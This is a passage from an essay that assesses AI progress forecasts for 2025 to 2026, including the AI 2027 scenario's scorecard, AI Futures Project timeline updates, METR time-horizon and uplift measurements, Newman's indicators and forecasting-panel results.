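The score for uplift, just 17%, was the most misleading. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that it was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the *level* of uplift, not how fast it was growing. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, came out after the scenario. Suppose the authors had assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and later decided that the true figure had been 1.0. If it rose to 1.1 by the end of the year, progress measured from the original starting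 point would be zero, even though AI had become more useful.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, because he and his co-authors had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result. They also acknowledged that they had clearly been wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and that they had overestimated how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of public attention. They may be right, but replacing a measure after it fails would let forecasters choose the test after seeing the result, which writing predictions in advance should prevent.

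The graders wrote the scenario themselves, so a high score would improve their reputation. However, they published their calculations and graded more harshly than at least one outsider. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September and concluded that progress was only about a month behind. Because the scenario was barely six months old, a one-month lag still means progress was at about 83% of the predicted pace.

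The time horizon at the end of 2026 is a more direct test of the scenario's acceleration. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 3 hours in May. If that doubles every four months, it would reach roughly 12 hours by the end of December. On the path that matches *AI 2027*, it would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks. METR should be able to tell from its newer, longer tasks whether models are anywhere near 120 hours.

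Naam argues that the original scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The scenario's prediction was made on METR's scale and came with a warning that real work might be much harder, so this gap isn't the right test of the forecast's accuracy. The gap still matters a great deal for takeoff, because a company has to automate its real research.

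### How the authors' own dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast when AI will reach a milestone they call an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their dates moved later during 2025 but earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

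Most of the evidence behind the change came from time horizons. Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the faster trend, and METR's revised tasks made that trend steeper. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Lowering that requirement was a judgement about what the measurement means, and it removes about 1.6 doublings from the remaining distance.

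Their August update barely changed the dates, but added forecasts based on revenue and coding uplift. The uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the gain's doubling time at five months and the uplift level for an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. If current uplift were 1.04, his rough lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

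The growth rate of uplift is the weaker input. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and Kokotajlo argues that a constant tendency to exaggerate would not explain such a rise. But the first figure is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise could come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were summarized. The authors found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

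METR's November report on Anthropic moved the forecasts much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a higher bar than an automated coder. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

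METR's estimates imply that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, so a measure that scored 17% in early 2026 was ahead of schedule by November. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees also reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

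Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median was later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

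When a model gives an observation such a low probability, the cause may be a bad model, a bad measurement or a real surprise. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 5% of the time if it were lower. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 should raise it to 40% after seeing METR's figure, so a lower speed-up would still be more likely. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model was wrong but couldn't tell which part. The surviving simulations come from the same model, so they are weak evidence for a date as early as February.

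Other readers were more cautious. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's own contribution is smaller than 1.7, and the main reason for the November update is weaker.

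Forecasts from different people would provide more support if they used different evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) reports that in 2026 another forecaster raised their probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That forecaster had also watched AI improve rapidly at coding tasks that are easy to check. The agreement suggests that people interpret such results similarly, but it doesn't show that the results will extend to the rest of research.

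### Newman's indicators for a slow and a fast path

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, published in early 2025, Steve Newman described a slow and a fast path to AGI and listed signs that would distinguish them. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Even on that path, he struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

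One of Newman's signs was sustained progress in reasoning models, possibly with superhuman scores on very hard tests such as FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). This supports the fast path, though the progress came slightly later than Newman hoped.

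Another condition was success on tasks without clear right answers. In METR's tests, models got better at designing evaluations over a year, but their designs still weren't useful, so AI has made progress toward this condition without meeting it.

Newman also wanted to see a larger model that improved in many areas at once, preferably before the end of 2025. No model released by then clearly met that description. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview fits the description better, but it came out a few months after the end of 2025.

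Adoption beyond enthusiasts points away from the fast path, since only about a fifth of US firms reported using AI in 2026. But Newman had already written that slow adoption would count against the fast path only if it also held back AI development or showed that AI was still inflexible.

The fifth sign was at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, perhaps one that let AI keep learning as it works. It is hard to name one that outsiders can confirm. Todd instead points out that the methods driving progress in March 2025 have all kept working. Companies may be hiding new methods, or AI may have got this far without the breakthroughs Newman thought necessary.

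By Newman's standard, 2026 falls short of the fast path. But he defines AGI as AI that can do almost every job, while a takeoff could begin once AI can do AI research. He called the acceleration of AI research probably the most important question, but left it off his public list because he doubted outsiders could see it. METR's November report gave outsiders a partial view. Its result doesn't rule out his slow path either, in which AI doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs but doesn't find them itself.

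### Forecasting panels and their results

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and members of the public. The experts' median forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The horizon on METR's chart had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. At one doubling every four months, it would have passed the experts' forecast about two weeks later and would be more than three times that forecast by the end of the year.

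The panel missed by more on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecast was 14%, and the institute compared it with an actual score of 33%. Todd, a panel member, gives the actual score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The two scores may come from different versions or parts of the test, but both are far above the forecast.

Todd compares these and other forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total was already $100 billion in July. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and not by much. Todd says that he and others mistakenly expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace. He says they also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small,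 though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Results for 2025 were more mixed than Todd's title implies. Respondents to a survey of forecasts for that year expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88%, but the best model reached 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises forecasters as a group to make only small changes to their expectations in response to overshooting. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 also looks too high.

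None of these questions was about how fast AI would improve once it did most AI research. Someone who underestimated progress on a benchmark should probably expect powerful AI sooner, but could reasonably keep the same view of takeoff speed.

### Why forecasts can move in opposite directions

Between August 2025 and July 2026, AI progress exceeded many of the LEAP panel's forecasts, but over the same period forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for the first "weakly general" AI later, to August 2028.

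The wording of the question explains some of this. A single system has to pass several specific tests, including a demanding conversation test and learning an old video game with limited practice. AI can transform programming without anyone building and testing such a system. The forecast date can also move later without any bad news. If a forecaster continues to think there is a 25% chance each year that some system will qualify, the median date is always about 2.4 years away, so after 11 months with no qualifying system, the median date is 11 months later.

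Broader definitions can change dates even more. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same definition moved answers by 10 to 15 years. Still, Sarma and colleagues find that people who share definitions and look at the same data often disagree widely.

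Prior expectations account for some of that disagreement. If one forecaster expects time horizons to double every three months and another expects seven, a result of four should move the first towards later dates and the second towards earlier ones, which brings their views closer together. People can also disagree about what a benchmark is worth. Epoch AI notes that someone may expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to AI that matches people at everything. Within the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo gave an earlier date for an automated coder than Lifland did, and the group's explanation lists different intuitions about where progress in coding agents would lead as one of the main reasons.

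Finally, the forecasts may rest on different assumptions about what people will do. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, while Metaculus forecasters predict when its milestone will actually arrive. If governments or companies decided to slow down, the Metaculus date should move later, but the AI Futures Project could leave its date unchanged.
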